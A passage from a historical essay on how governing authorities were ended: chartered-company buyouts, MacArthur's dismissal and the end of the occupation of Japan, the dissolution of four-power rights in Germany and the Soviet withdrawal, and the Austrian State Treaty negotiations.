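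Payment may also encourage the next conquest. Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader, accepted the Niger purchase but warned that chartered companies drew the country into new responsibilities before it noticed. If investors expect the state to buy whatever a company conquers, they can keep the profits and pass much of the cost on to the state. Dillon predicted that the British South Africa Company would cite the Niger payment as a precedent and ask for £10 million. The company asked for almost £8 million, though it based its legal claim on the rules about agents, not on the Niger payment.

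The payments may still have been sensible, even if much of this objection is right. Refusing to pay would not have returned the land to the people who had lost it, because the successor governments wanted it for settlers or for themselves. The objection is stronger against letting the companies keep land and mineral rights. Unlike a cash payment, which settled their claims once, these rights let them go on profiting from the conquest for decades, at the expense of whoever governed next. Southern Rhodesia paid the Company another £2 million for its mineral rights there in 1933, according to Hansard (1933). The Company kept its mineral rights in Northern Rhodesia until 1964, when it gave them up for £4 million just before Zambia's independence.

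## Ending the occupation of Japan, 1945 to 1952

Unlike the chartered companies, whose shareholders wanted payment before they gave up governing, the Allied headquarters that ran Japan from 1945 had no shareholders. It was a military command, and in April 1951 President Harry Truman replaced its head with a single order. A year later a peace treaty ended its power to govern Japan, but most of the American troops stayed.

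### Who gave the orders

Japan formally surrendered on 2 September 1945. Truman had made General Douglas MacArthur the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. In a message of 6 September, Truman told MacArthur that his authority over Japan was "supreme" (Truman Library, 1945). The Japanese were not to question its extent. But MacArthur was also an American officer and took instructions from the president through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

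The other Allies had much less influence. The American policy paper of the same date, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Politico-Military Problems in the Far East* (1945), reserved the choice of commander to the United States and put American policy first if the Allies disagreed. In December 1945 the main Allies agreed to set up a Far Eastern Commission of eleven countries to decide policy for Japan. Under its terms of reference, given in the US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in Australia (Minter)* (1945), the Commission could act only by a majority that included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The US government turned the Commission's decisions into directives and sent them to MacArthur. It could also issue interim directives on urgent matters that the Commission had not yet covered, but not to change Japan's constitution,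 its government as a whole or the system of Allied control.

American officials were reassured because they could veto any change to what MacArthur was already doing. The Australian diplomat Eggleston was less sure. He pointed out in *Eggleston to Evatt* that the agreement did not validate the existing directives and that any member could ask the Commission to review them. He was right about the text, but the Commission still could not change a directive without American consent.

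The same four powers also had to agree before the Commission could dissolve. The Soviet Union could therefore veto ending the Commission, but the terms of reference did not specify who could end the occupation.

### Governing through Japanese ministries

American planners at first intended to run Japan directly. According to the National Diet Library, Japan's parliamentary library, they switched to indirect control in August 1945, as Japan moved towards surrender. The policy paper explains that the United States wanted to use as few of its own troops and resources as it could.

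MacArthur had signed three proclamations that pointed to direct military government, with military courts and an occupation currency. On 3 September the Japanese foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, hurried to see him and promised that Japan's own government would issue whatever orders he needed. MacArthur agreed and suspended the proclamations, according to *Winners in Peace* (Finn, 1992), a history by an American diplomat who had worked in his headquarters. From then on he gave his orders to the Japanese government, which carried them out.

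Japan therefore had a cabinet, a parliament and a working civil service throughout the occupation, and they could take over as soon as the headquarters stopped giving orders. In India in 1858, the Crown had needed an Act of Parliament to keep the East India Company's officials at their posts. The Americans, however, depended on Japanese officials who might weaken their reforms. Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for about two-thirds of the occupation, was especially good at softening orders he disliked.

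About 430,000 American soldiers were in Japan at the end of 1945, according to Wikipedia's *Occupation of Japan*. In the summer of 1950 the United States sent all four army divisions it had stationed in Japan, more than 80,000 men, to fight in Korea. MacArthur ordered Yoshida to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000, which American officers privately regarded as the beginning of a new army. Japanese ministries kept obeying MacArthur's headquarters after most of its combat troops had left. By then they had good reasons to cooperate besides fear, since American military purchases were reviving Japan's economy and Yoshida wanted a generous peace treaty.

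### The dismissal of MacArthur

MacArthur did not always do what Washington wanted. In 1949 the State and Army departments told him to give Japan a mobile police reserve and a national investigative bureau. He improved police training and equipment but ignored the rest. In April 1950 Yoshida sent his finance minister to Washington with an offer to let American forces stay after a peace treaty. He told MacArthur that the trip was about economics, because he knew how much the general disliked other people dealing with Washington. When MacArthur's staff found out, they refused for a time to see the minister.

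Truman dismissed MacArthur, who also commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, over the war there. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China, but Truman was trying to keep it limited. In December 1950 Truman ordered officials to get clearance before making public statements on foreign and military policy. On 20 March 1951 the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that Truman was about to offer talks on a settlement. Within days MacArthur issued his own statement on China's military weakness. A Republican congressman then published a letter in which MacArthur supported opening a second front against China.

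On 11 April Truman relieved MacArthur of all his commands, "effective at once", according to the Truman Library (1951). MacArthur heard the news from his wife during a lunch he was giving in Tokyo. He later told his political adviser that he suspected a plot in Washington, but made no attempt to stay. He believed he had lost all official standing as soon as the order arrived, and at first he refused farewell visits from Yoshida and the emperor. His successor, General Matthew Ridgway, reached Tokyo on 14 April. Two days later MacArthur flew home, and thousands of Japanese lined the road to the airport.

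American Heritage's *Truman Vs. MacArthur* (2026) calls MacArthur's dismissal the severest test of civilian control of the military in American history. The dismissal was politically dangerous for Truman because MacArthur was a war hero with powerful friends in Congress. But there was little risk that the army would side with MacArthur. The United States commissioned and paid his officers, the Joint Chiefs all agreed that he should go, and Ridgway was already commanding American troops in Korea. To stay in Tokyo, MacArthur would have had to persuade other officers to mutiny during a war, with an army that needed supplies from across the Pacific.

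MacArthur could not expect help from the Japanese government either. It had obeyed him because he held the post, and on the day it dismissed him, Washington told Yoshida that American policy had not changed. Supporting MacArthur would have put the peace treaty at risk. MacArthur lost his command by obeying the order, but he could still argue for his views, and within weeks he was defending them before two Senate committees.

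Truman removed MacArthur in wartime, whereas the East India Company's directors had backed down over removing Warren Hastings. Truman's order took hours to arrive, while the directors' orders took months. But fast communications and a national army do not guarantee obedience. The government in Tokyo failed to stop the Japanese officers who decided to invade Manchuria in 1931, and Finn compares MacArthur's independence to theirs. MacArthur had defied Truman in public statements, but he had not attacked China without permission.

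MacArthur's dismissal is good evidence for the obedience reading of the superior-force condition. The US government did not need the strength to defeat him, because his troops would not have fought against it on his behalf. But Truman had replaced only the commander. The headquarters kept its staff and powers under Ridgway, and to end it the US government had to decide that it no longer wanted to govern Japan.

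### Why Washington moved towards a treaty

The United States proposed a peace conference in 1947, but the Soviet Union insisted that the four main powers draft the treaty, which would have given Moscow a veto. Dean Acheson, secretary of state from 1949, wanted a treaty soon. He thought the West could not contain the Soviet Union while also holding down Germany and Japan, and that both former enemies should become allies.

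The American military was the main obstacle to a peace treaty. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep bases in Japan and also wanted the Soviet Union and the government in control of China to sign the treaty. Acheson pointed out that these demands together made any treaty impossible. In May 1950 Truman put John Foster Dulles, a Republican lawyer who later became secretary of state, in charge of the negotiations. The Korean War began the next month. Some officials saw this as a reason to wait, but Dulles argued that it made securing Japan's friendship more urgent.

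The State and Defense departments agreed in September that the treaty must let the United States keep forces in Japan "where, for so long, and to such extent as it deems necessary". Dulles assured the defense secretary that the draft did this. The military could then accept the end of the occupation, much as the British South Africa Company could accept the end of its rule once it knew it would keep its minerals.

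Yoshida was willing to provide the bases, partly because Japan had no army. But he resisted pressure to build one quickly, saying that Japan could not afford it and that the public opposed it. In talks with Dulles in early 1951, he agreed to a modest start on rearmament, and the two sides settled the outline of both treaties.

### The peace treaty

Fifty-two countries met in San Francisco in September 1951 to conclude a peace treaty whose text was already settled. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed amendments, including a ban on foreign troops in Japan after the treaty took effect. Acheson, who chaired the conference, ruled them out of order, and a large majority supported him. Japan and 48 other countries signed on 8 September. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused, and India, Burma and Yugoslavia had stayed away.

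China had suffered more than most from Japan's war, but it had no delegate at the peace conference. Britain and the United States could not agree on whether to invite the Communist government in Beijing or the Nationalist one on Taiwan, so they invited neither. They also left out South Korea. Japan was supposed to decide for itself which Chinese government to make peace with. But in December 1951, Dulles handed Yoshida a draft letter promising to deal with Taiwan, and Yoshida signed it with only small changes.

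Article 23 of the *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951, in The World and Japan Database) avoided a Soviet veto. The treaty would take effect once Japan and a majority of eleven named countries had ratified it. That majority had to include the United States as "the principal occupying Power". The Soviet Union was not among the eleven, and it could do little about this because it had no troops in Japan, unlike in Germany, where it had an army and its own zone.

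Article 1 of the peace treaty recognised the Japanese people's full sovereignty over Japan. Article 6 required the Allies to withdraw all occupation forces as soon as possible, and within 90 days of the treaty taking effect. But it allowed foreign troops to stay under a separate agreement between Japan and one or more of the Allies. Japan also accepted that everything done under the occupation's orders was legally valid, and promised not to prosecute or sue Allied nationals for it. The Allies in turn gave up their claim to the direct military costs of the occupation.

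Article 3 left Okinawa and the other southern islands under American rule. Japan agreed to support any American proposal to hold them as a United Nations trusteeship. Until then, the United States could exercise "all and any powers of administration, legislation and jurisdiction" there. The article set no deadline for the proposal, and the United States never made such a proposal.

The US Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 10 in March 1952. Washington had delayed bringing it into force until Japan signed several other agreements, including one on the legal status of American troops. The occupation ended on 28 April 1952 without a ceremony.

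### The security treaties of 1951 and 1960

Yoshida had signed a second treaty on the afternoon of the San Francisco signing, alone because he knew it was unpopular. The *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951, The World and Japan Database) allowed the United States to keep land, air and sea forces "in and about Japan". It could use them to defend Japan, though it did not have to, and for operations elsewhere in the Far East. If the Japanese government asked, American troops could also put down large riots that a foreign power had instigated. Japan could not give bases to any other country without American consent.

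The treaty had no end date and would expire only when both governments agreed that some other arrangement could keep the peace in the area. Each government could therefore veto ending it, which in practice mattered far more to Japan because the foreign troops were on its soil.

The two governments replaced the treaty in 1960. The new one committed the United States to defend Japan and dropped the clause on riots. It was open-ended like the old one, but after ten years either side could leave by giving a year's notice. Many Japanese still opposed the alliance, and huge protests in Tokyo led to the cancellation of a visit by President Dwight Eisenhower. Either government has been able to give notice since 1970, but neither has done so.

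### Did the occupation end in 1952?

One view is that the occupation only changed its legal form. Finn does not go that far, but writes that American forces "were not departing" on 28 April 1952 and that most would stay under the new agreements. Japan negotiated those agreements while the United States still governed it and could withhold the peace treaty, so Yoshida could hardly have refused the bases and expected the occupation to end on the same terms. The promise about Taiwan suggests that Washington also expected to guide Japan's foreign policy.

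The other view is that the occupation did end, because the Americans could no longer give orders to Japanese ministries. Japan's government used its independence when the United States pressed it to build an army of about 300,000 men, and in 1954 it authorised a force of only 152,115. Japanese negotiators had also refused to put their forces under an American commander in an emergency, accepting only a duty to consult. The government undid parts of the occupation's police reforms in 1954 and of its local school board reforms in 1956.

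For mainland Japan, the second view is better, because the headquarters in Tokyo lost all its power to govern. The first view is right about the troops, whose presence Japan could not end on its own before the 1970s. The US Department of War gives a figure of about 55,000 American troops in Japan in 2020, down from 430,000 in 1945, but much of that fall was unrelated to the treaties.

### Okinawa until 1972

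The United States continued to govern Okinawa. In January 1951 Yoshida had suggested that Japan lease the islands to the United States or share in running them, but Dulles firmly refused. MacArthur had advised him to tell the Japanese that the subject was not open to discussion. According to Okinawa Prefecture, the islands' local government today, Japan regained its independence in exchange for separation from Okinawa.

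The Communist victory in China and the Korean War had made the islands much more valuable to American planners, who began building large permanent bases. According to the prefecture, the military took land for these bases and paid no rent in the early years. The military claimed that the laws of war gave it this right because it had continued to use land captured in the fighting of 1945. People on Okinawa had no treaty of their own to appeal to and no vote in Washington, and protests over land spread across the island.

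In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato agreed that the United States would return Okinawa to Japan. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2010* (2010) lists this alongside their agreement to continue the security treaty. Japan was then months away from being able to give notice to end the treaty. This probably helped Sato, because Washington had more to lose from a Japan that wanted to leave the alliance than from ceasing to govern the islands.

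Japan took over the administration of Okinawa in May 1972, twenty years after the occupation of the mainland ended, but the American bases stayed. Okinawa Prefecture counted 39,350 American service members there that month, at 87 facilities covering about 28,700 hectares. By 1993 the number of facilities had fallen by half, but their total area had shrunk by only about a seventh.

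## Ending four-power authority in Germany, 1945 to 1994

In Germany, unlike in Japan, the Soviet Union had an army, a zone of its own and an equal share in supreme authority over the whole country. The four victorious powers governed Germany jointly through a council until it broke down in 1948, but they kept their legal authority until March 1991. The last Russian soldiers left in August 1994, after Germany had paid billions of marks towards their return.

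### Four governments take supreme authority

Unlike Japan, Germany had no government left to carry out the occupiers' orders by June 1945, because British forces had arrested Hitler's successor, Karl Dönitz, and his ministers in May. On 5 June the American, Soviet, British and French commanders signed a declaration in Berlin in which their governments assumed "supreme authority with respect to Germany". This included all the powers of the German government, the high command and every state, municipal and local authority (CVCE, *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany*, 1945). The four governments did not annex Germany, but they reserved the right to decide its borders and status later.

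A second document issued the same day, the *Statement by the Governments of the United Kingdom, the United States* (German History in Documents and Images, 1945), set out how the four governments would use these powers. Each commander would govern his own zone on instructions from his government. The four commanders would jointly decide matters affecting Germany as a whole in the Allied Control Council, "whose decisions shall be unanimous". This arrangement would apply while Germany carried out the basic requirements of surrender, and a "separate agreement" would cover the period after that. Neither document set an end date or a procedure for ending the arrangement if the four governments could not agree.

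The Council had no soldiers of its own. On its first day, according to the US State Department's *Policy Toward Germany*, the Soviet commander, Marshal Zhukov, refused to let it do any business until American and British troops withdrew from a large area they still held in the zone assigned to the Soviets. Two days later a member of the Commons asked whether the four zones would have a common policy. The prime minister could only read out the paragraph on unanimity, which Hansard records him calling the best answer he could give.

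The Council passed laws, including ones that dissolved the Nazi party and abolished the state of Prussia. But each member could block the Council without losing any authority in his own zone. The American commander's orders, reproduced by ibiblio, required him to follow the Council's agreed policies and, where there were none, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington. In Austria the same four powers soon adopted a voting rule that made it harder for one of them to block a law.

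### The walkout of 20 March 1948

In December 1947 the four foreign ministers again failed to agree on Germany's future. The United States, Britain and France then met in London with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, without inviting the Soviet Union, to plan a government for the western zones.

Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, Zhukov's successor, chaired the Council's 82nd meeting on 20 March 1948. Murphy (1948) described the meeting in a telegram to Washington, *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary*. Sokolovsky demanded to know what the London conference had decided and what orders his colleagues had received. They replied that the conference had only made recommendations and that they had no orders yet. The British member added that the Soviet side had not told the Council about its own actions in its zone. Sokolovsky then read a prepared statement,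 declared the meeting adjourned and left with his whole delegation. General Lucius Clay, the American commander, called it "a deliberate discourtesy", according to Time.

Sokolovsky accused the western powers of "destroying the Control Council and burying it" (*Statement by Vassili Sokolovsky*, 1948). He had a point about the London talks, because a plan for a West German state plainly affected Germany as a whole. But the council needed all four votes to act and had long been deadlocked on the main questions, while both sides made policy in their own zones. The founding agreement (extract from CVCE) required the council to meet at least once every ten days and let any member call a meeting, but no member called one after the Soviet walkout.

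### Why the powers outlived the meetings

The 1945 declaration gave supreme authority to the four governments, not to the Council, so a government kept its share of that authority when its delegate walked out of a Council meeting.

None of the four powers wanted to give up its share of authority, mainly because of Berlin. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone, but each power governed a sector of it. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors. The United States replied in a note, part of which survives in a United Nations document. It argued that its right to be in Berlin came from exactly the same source as the Soviet right, so Moscow could not rely on the wartime agreements while denying them to the others. It added that in 1945 it had withdrawn its troops from the area Zhukov wanted only because it was counting on free access to Berlin.

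If the western powers had declared that four-power authority had ended, they would have undermined the legal basis for their garrisons in Berlin, while the Soviet Union would have lost its claim to a say in the rest of Germany by doing the same. No power could end the arrangement for the others without the agreement of all four. Each therefore had a veto over ending, meaning that it could keep the joint authority in existence by refusing to agree to end it. Keeping this veto took almost no effort or money, since a government did not have to attend meetings, pay for a staff or cooperate with the other three.

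Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to bypass the veto in November 1958. He gave the western powers six months to accept a new status for Berlin, and threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes if they didn't. They refused, and he let the deadline pass. The four powers kept up some of their joint work. They guarded Nazi war criminals together in Spandau prison until 1987, for example, and their officers ran an air safety centre in the Control Council's old building.

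### Two German states with limited sovereignty

The Federal Republic of Germany was founded in the western zones in May 1949. That September the three western powers replaced their military governors with a High Commission of three civilians. Under an Occupation Statute, the West German government ran most domestic affairs, while the High Commission kept control of disarmament, foreign policy and reparations. The three powers could also take back full authority if they thought their security required it. They could settle most questions by majority vote, whereas any one of the four powers could block decisions in the Control Council.

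The Korean War made the United States want a West German army, which gave the West German government bargaining power. The first treaties to end the occupation were tied to a plan for a joint European army, and they failed in 1954 when the French parliament rejected that plan. Revised treaties took effect on 5 May 1955, ending the Occupation Statute and dissolving the High Commission. West Germany joined NATO within days. Most of the foreign troops stayed, as they had in Japan.

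The western powers also kept reserved rights over Berlin and over "Germany as a whole", including reunification and a peace settlement. These rights had little effect on daily life in West Germany but mattered more in West Berlin, where the three commandants remained the highest authority. Lufthansa, the West German airline, could not fly to the city because only American, British and French airlines were allowed to use the air corridors.

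East Germany became a state in October 1949. The Soviet Union declared it sovereign in 1954 but kept its own rights under the four-power agreements. It also kept its army there, though it dropped "occupation" from the army's name that year. The East German government depended on this army, which had put down an uprising against it in June 1953. When both German states prepared to join the United Nations in the early 1970s, the four powers jointly declared that membership would not affect their rights.

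### What each government wanted in 1990

East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989. A month later, at the Soviet Union's request, the four powers' ambassadors met in the Control Council's old building. The meeting angered the West German government because it looked as if the victors meant to settle Germany's future without the Germans. On 13 February 1990, at a conference in Ottawa, the foreign ministers of the two German states and the four powers agreed to hold talks, known as Two Plus Four. Gunold (2021), in *Abzug unter Beobachtung*, a German dissertation on the Soviet withdrawal, notes that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had preferred "Four plus Two", to stress the role of the victors.

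West Germany wanted unification, full sovereignty and continued membership of NATO, but at first it did not insist that every Soviet soldier leave. On 6 February its foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his British counterpart that Moscow would want to keep troops in East Germany, though perhaps not all 380,000 of them. A paper from his ministry the next day argued that such a force was no longer justified because it was twice the size of East Germany's army. After free elections in March, the East German government wanted to unite quickly with West Germany, so Moscow lost the ally that had needed its troops.

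The United States mainly wanted to keep a united Germany in NATO. According to *Victor's Justice, American Style* in The National Interest, Secretary of State James Baker feared that the CSCE, a forum that included the Soviet Union, might replace NATO, and the French had ideas for a new security order built on the CSCE. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher disliked the speed of unification but also wanted Germany in NATO. Poland, which had gained German land in 1945, wanted a firm promise about its border and sent its foreign minister to the Paris session.

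Gorbachev wanted a neutral Germany, or at least for western troops to leave when Soviet troops did. Moscow thought it could press for this by keeping its army in Germany and refusing to give up its four-power rights. But as the historian Hanns Jürgen Küsters, quoted in Gunold, points out, the Soviet Union would still have had to pay for the troops if it had kept its rights.

### The bargain of July 1990

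That cost would rise sharply on 1 July, when East Germany adopted the West German mark and the Soviet army had to start paying for local goods and services in a currency that Moscow could not print and could barely afford. In May the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, concluded that the troops could not stay for long. Soviet diplomats began instead to ask West Germany to pay for the withdrawal, including homes for the returning soldiers. At a summit in the United States a few weeks later, Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could choose its own alliance.

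Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, flew to Moscow in mid-July to confirm this. His ministers still disagreed about how large an army Germany should offer to keep. Genscher thought 280,000 would satisfy Gorbachev, the defence minister wanted 395,000, and Kohl and Genscher quarrelled about it on the plane. On 15 July Gorbachev told Kohl that Germany could have full sovereignty and that a separate treaty could let Soviet troops stay for three or four years. He did not want them to stay as an occupation force.

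The next day, at Arkhyz in the Caucasus, Gorbachev surprised the Germans by proposing to withdraw 195,000 men over five to seven years. Kohl reminded him of what he had said in Moscow and of the financial help on offer. He also warned that Soviet soldiers would find life hard in a country changing so fast. Gorbachev agreed to withdraw them all by the end of 1994.

### The treaty of 12 September 1990

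The six foreign ministers signed the Two Plus Four Treaty in Moscow. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991). Its main terms were:

- The united Germany would consist of West Germany, East Germany and Berlin. It had no claims to any other territory and would confirm its border with Poland in a separate treaty.
- Germany would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and would cut its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years.
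- Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994. Until then, the only German forces in the east would be territorial units outside NATO's structures. After that, German NATO units could move in, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not.
- Germany could belong to any alliance it chose.
- The four powers ended their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole and dissolved "all related Four Power institutions". Germany would have full sovereignty.

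Those institutions included the Control Council, which had last met forty-two years earlier. Formally, the limit of 370,000 troops was a promise West Germany had already made at the Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe, and the four powers only took note of it. This let Germany accept the limit as part of a general reduction of forces in Europe, not as a condition the victors had imposed.

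The treaty would take effect only when Germany and all four powers had ratified it, whereas a majority had been enough for the peace treaty with Japan. The Soviet parliament could therefore have delayed the German treaty for months or rejected it. So on 1 October 1990 the four powers suspended their rights from the moment of unification until the treaty took effect. Germany united on 3 October and could act as a sovereign state from that day. The Soviet Union was the last to ratify, and the treaty took effect on 15 March 1991.

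### The price and the withdrawal

Germany would give the Soviet Union 12 billion marks, about $8 billion at the time, over four years, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Abkommen vom 9. Oktober 1990* (1990), a bill before the German parliament.

| Purpose | Million marks |
|---|---|
| Housing in the Soviet Union for returning soldiers | 7,800 |
| Upkeep of the troops until they left | 3,000 |
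| Transport | 1,000 |
| Retraining | 200 |

Germany also lent the Soviet Union 3 billion marks for five years without interest, which would cost the German budget another 1.5 billion. Gunold notes that Bonn tried not to appear to be paying for foreign troops on its soil, since a sovereign country should not have to. The agreement therefore made the Soviet side responsible for the costs of its army and described the German money as a contribution.

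When the withdrawal began, 337,800 Soviet soldiers and 208,400 relatives and civilian staff had to leave, according to the German government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag's *Abzug der Westgruppe der sowjetischen Streitkräfte aus den neuen Bundesländern* (1991). The Federation of American Scientists' *The European Context* gives 363,700 military personnel for October 1990. Both figures could be right, because Gorbachev had been reducing the force since 1989. The grant came to roughly 35,000 marks per soldier, based on the German figure.

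The government insisted in the same answer that the duty to withdraw did not depend on progress with the housing. In practice the two were hard to separate, because Germany paid in instalments and a German state bank had to approve every building contract. This gave Moscow a reason to keep to the timetable and Germany a way to respond if it did not. The Soviet army was ahead of schedule on some items, and by mid-1991 it had removed more tanks than planned for the whole year.

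The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and Russia took over the army and the obligation to withdraw it. A year later Russia agreed to finish four months early, and Germany added 550 million marks for housing. The last soldiers left on 31 August 1994, according to DW's *Remembering Russia's Retreat* (2004). The military historian John Erickson called the withdrawal "the largest strategic withdrawal in modern history" in The Moscow Times' *Russians to Make Last March of WWII*.

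### Why Moscow agreed

Nobody could have driven the Soviet army out of Germany. NATO would not have attacked a nuclear power to do it, and the East German army was much too small. Gorbachev could also have ordered Soviet troops to stop the protests of 1989, as they had stopped the uprising of 1953, but they stayed in their barracks. The case is therefore strong evidence against the battle reading of the superior-force condition, which holds that an authority can be removed only by a force able to defeat it in battle.

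Money is the most common explanation for the Soviet withdrawal. Sarotte (2010), in *Perpetuating U.S. Preeminence*, argues that Washington and Bonn took advantage of Gorbachev's political weakness and his willingness to put his country's finances ahead of its security. She quotes Robert Gates, then the American deputy national security adviser, on the plan "to bribe the Soviets out". This fits the supply reading only loosely, because West Germany did not cut off the Soviet army's supplies. The currency union made those supplies far more expensive, and West Germany then offered to pay if the army left. The British South Africa Company had faced a similar choice, since governing cost it money and it would be paid only once it stopped.

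But Gorbachev had started to reduce the army before anyone offered him money. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet forces by half a million men, including some in East Germany, because he could not otherwise pay for reform at home. Some historians believe that the Kremlin had decided what to do with its troops in East Germany before the Wall fell. Gunold doubts that it would have withdrawn them all without a matching western withdrawal, since that would have risked its standing as a victor. The Soviet documents that might settle the question are missing. The German money probably did more to set the date and terms of the withdrawal than to change Gorbachev's mind about whether the army was worth keeping.

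The Soviet army was also in poor condition. In the spring and summer of 1990, West German intelligence reported drunkenness, corruption, weapons sales and protests outside its bases. The reports may have exaggerated the public's hostility, since 94% of East Germans surveyed that year said the soldiers did not disturb their daily lives. Even so, an army in this state would have been little use as a threat.

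Soviet commanders did not want to leave Germany. Days before Kohl's visit, the defence ministry in Moscow described the troops as a guarantee against a revival of Nazism and warned against repeating the hasty withdrawals from Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The commanders in Germany still carried out the order to withdraw. In August 1991 the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, joined a coup against Gorbachev that collapsed within three days. Nobody knows whether the withdrawal would have continued if the coup had succeeded.

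Gorbachev may also have thought he was getting more than the treaty gave him. In early 1990 Genscher proposed that NATO rule out expanding towards the Soviet border, according to a cable quoted in Nukewatch's *NATO Expansion*. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson argues in an article on Russia Matters that American officials repeated such informal assurances throughout the talks. The treaty, however, restricted foreign troops only in the former East Germany. NATO later admitted Poland and other former Soviet allies, and Russian leaders have complained of broken promises since. Moscow received the money and the limit on the German army, which were in writing. But by the time it objected to NATO's expansion, it had given up its veto and withdrawn its troops.

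### How much the veto mattered

The four-power rights were arguably a formality by 1990. Hans-Georg Wieck, then the head of West German intelligence, later said that events had already ended the division of Germany, and that the talks only wound up the victors' remaining rights. The payments partly support him. All four powers could veto the end of their authority, but Germany paid only the Soviet Union, the one power whose army it wanted to leave.

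The veto still determined who had to agree. Without it, the two German states could have united by a treaty between themselves and negotiated with Moscow only about its troops. The veto gave Britain and France a formal say in a unification that neither could have prevented by other means, and it let all four powers insist on settling the Polish border and the size of the German army first. This benefited Germany's neighbours, who had good reason to want both commitments in a binding treaty.

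That benefit came with decades of incomplete sovereignty for Germans, who had no vote on how long it would last. This was possible because the 1945 documents required unanimity and left the ending to a later agreement. The United Nations mandate in Kosovo also has no end date and carries a similar risk. With an expiry clause in Germany, each power would have needed the consent of the other three to extend the joint authority, rather than to end it. The western powers would probably have refused such a clause once the blockade began, because they would have lost their legal right to stay in Berlin when the authority expired.

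## The Austrian State Treaty and the withdrawal of four armies in 1955

The four powers that took over Germany in 1945 also divided Austria into zones, and each could veto ending the joint authority there, as in Germany. Yet all four armies had left Austria by the end of October 1955, thirty-five years before the settlement on Germany. It helped that the elections of November 1945 had given Austria a single government, which all four powers recognised, and that from June 1946 no single power could stop that government from passing ordinary laws.

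### An objection that needed four votes

The UK Foreign Office's *Control Machinery and Zones of Occupation in Austria* (1946) contains the agreement of 28 June 1946, which required Austria's government to submit every law to the Allied Council. Each power had one member on the Council. If the Council did not object within thirty-one days, the government could assume that it approved and publish the law. The Council's decisions, including a decision to object, had to be unanimous.

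The Council could object to an Austrian tax law only if all its members agreed. If it received such a law on 1 March and the Soviet member disliked it, he had a month to argue against it. If even one colleague refused to join him, the law could take effect in early April. The unanimity rule in the Control Council in Berlin let one power block a law, whereas in Austria disagreement among the occupiers let the Austrians get their way, so their parliament became freer as the occupiers quarrelled more.

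Constitutional laws still needed the Council's written approval, so any one power could block them. When the Council did not act, each member could act alone in his own zone on certain subjects, including German-owned property. The agreement would stay in force until all four powers agreed to change or end it. Austria therefore had no power to make any of the armies leave, even though it could make most of its own laws.

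The four powers at least kept Austria in one piece. In February 1948 the Austrian communists proposed splitting it as Germany was splitting, but the Soviet leadership refused. According to *Soviet-Austrian relations 1945–1955*, the introduction to a history based partly on Soviet sources, the leadership was probably afraid that western Austria would then unite with West Germany.

### What blocked the treaty

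Talks on a treaty began in 1947. Diplomats called it a State Treaty, not a peace treaty, because Germany had annexed Austria in 1938 and no Austrian state had fought in the war. They held about 400 meetings, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*. In the summer of 1947, a special commission met 65 times to list the German assets in Austria, which the Allies had agreed in 1945 to take. The Soviet Union was already running the assets in the east, which included oilfields, factories and a Danube shipping company.

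Yugoslavia also claimed territory in Carinthia, in southern Austria, and the Soviet Union publicly supported the claim. In the summer of 1948, just after Stalin broke with the Yugoslav leader, Tito, a Soviet diplomat in Rome reportedly complained that the claim was preventing a treaty. *The Austrian State Treaty and the International Decision Making Process in 1955* (Stourzh, 2007) cites this remark, along with later Soviet documents suggesting that the claim was not the main obstacle for long. By November 1949 the Western powers were ready to compromise and sign, but Stalin no longer was. In January 1950 the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, let the talks continue but gave its negotiators no room to agree on anything. Starting in May 1950, Moscow also tied the treaty to a dispute over Trieste, a port that both Italy and Yugoslavia wanted.

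Stalin had reasons to wait. The official justification for keeping Soviet troops in Hungary was to protect the supply lines to Austria, and leaving Austria would have removed it. Austria might also be useful in bargaining over Germany. The Western powers feared that the communists would try to overthrow the Austrian government once Western troops had gone.

No outside body could break the deadlock. According to United Nations minutes, when the General Assembly discussed Austria, India's delegate said that the Assembly could only appeal to the great powers' goodwill, since only those powers could decide the substance of the question.

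After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors eased controls in the Soviet zone. Julius Raab, who became Austria's chancellor that April, thanked them publicly and asked Austrians to stop provoking the Soviet Union. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, his foreign minister, Leopold Figl, offered to pay $150 million for the German assets and to let the Soviet Union exploit 60% of Austria's oil production, according to Time's *Revolving Defense*. Figl also promised that Austria would join no alliance and allow no foreign bases. John Foster Dulles, now the American secretary of state, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Washington would accept Swiss-style neutrality if Austria chose it freely.

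Molotov wanted the treaty itself to make Austria neutral, but he also wanted the occupying troops to stay until there was a peace treaty with Germany. Figl pointed out that these demands contradicted each other, and the conference failed.

### The bargain in Moscow

On 8 February 1955 Molotov announced that the Austrian question should be settled soon. The Soviet leaders had argued about it privately. One of them, Anastas Mikoyan, later described three meetings to the party's Central Committee and said that Molotov had clashed fiercely with Nikolai Bulganin, who became prime minister that February. The Foreign Ministry wanted a right to send troops back into Austria, which would have let Moscow undo the withdrawal whenever it chose. The leadership refused, probably in late March. Stourzh finds no trace of the idea in the ministry's papers after the 24th.

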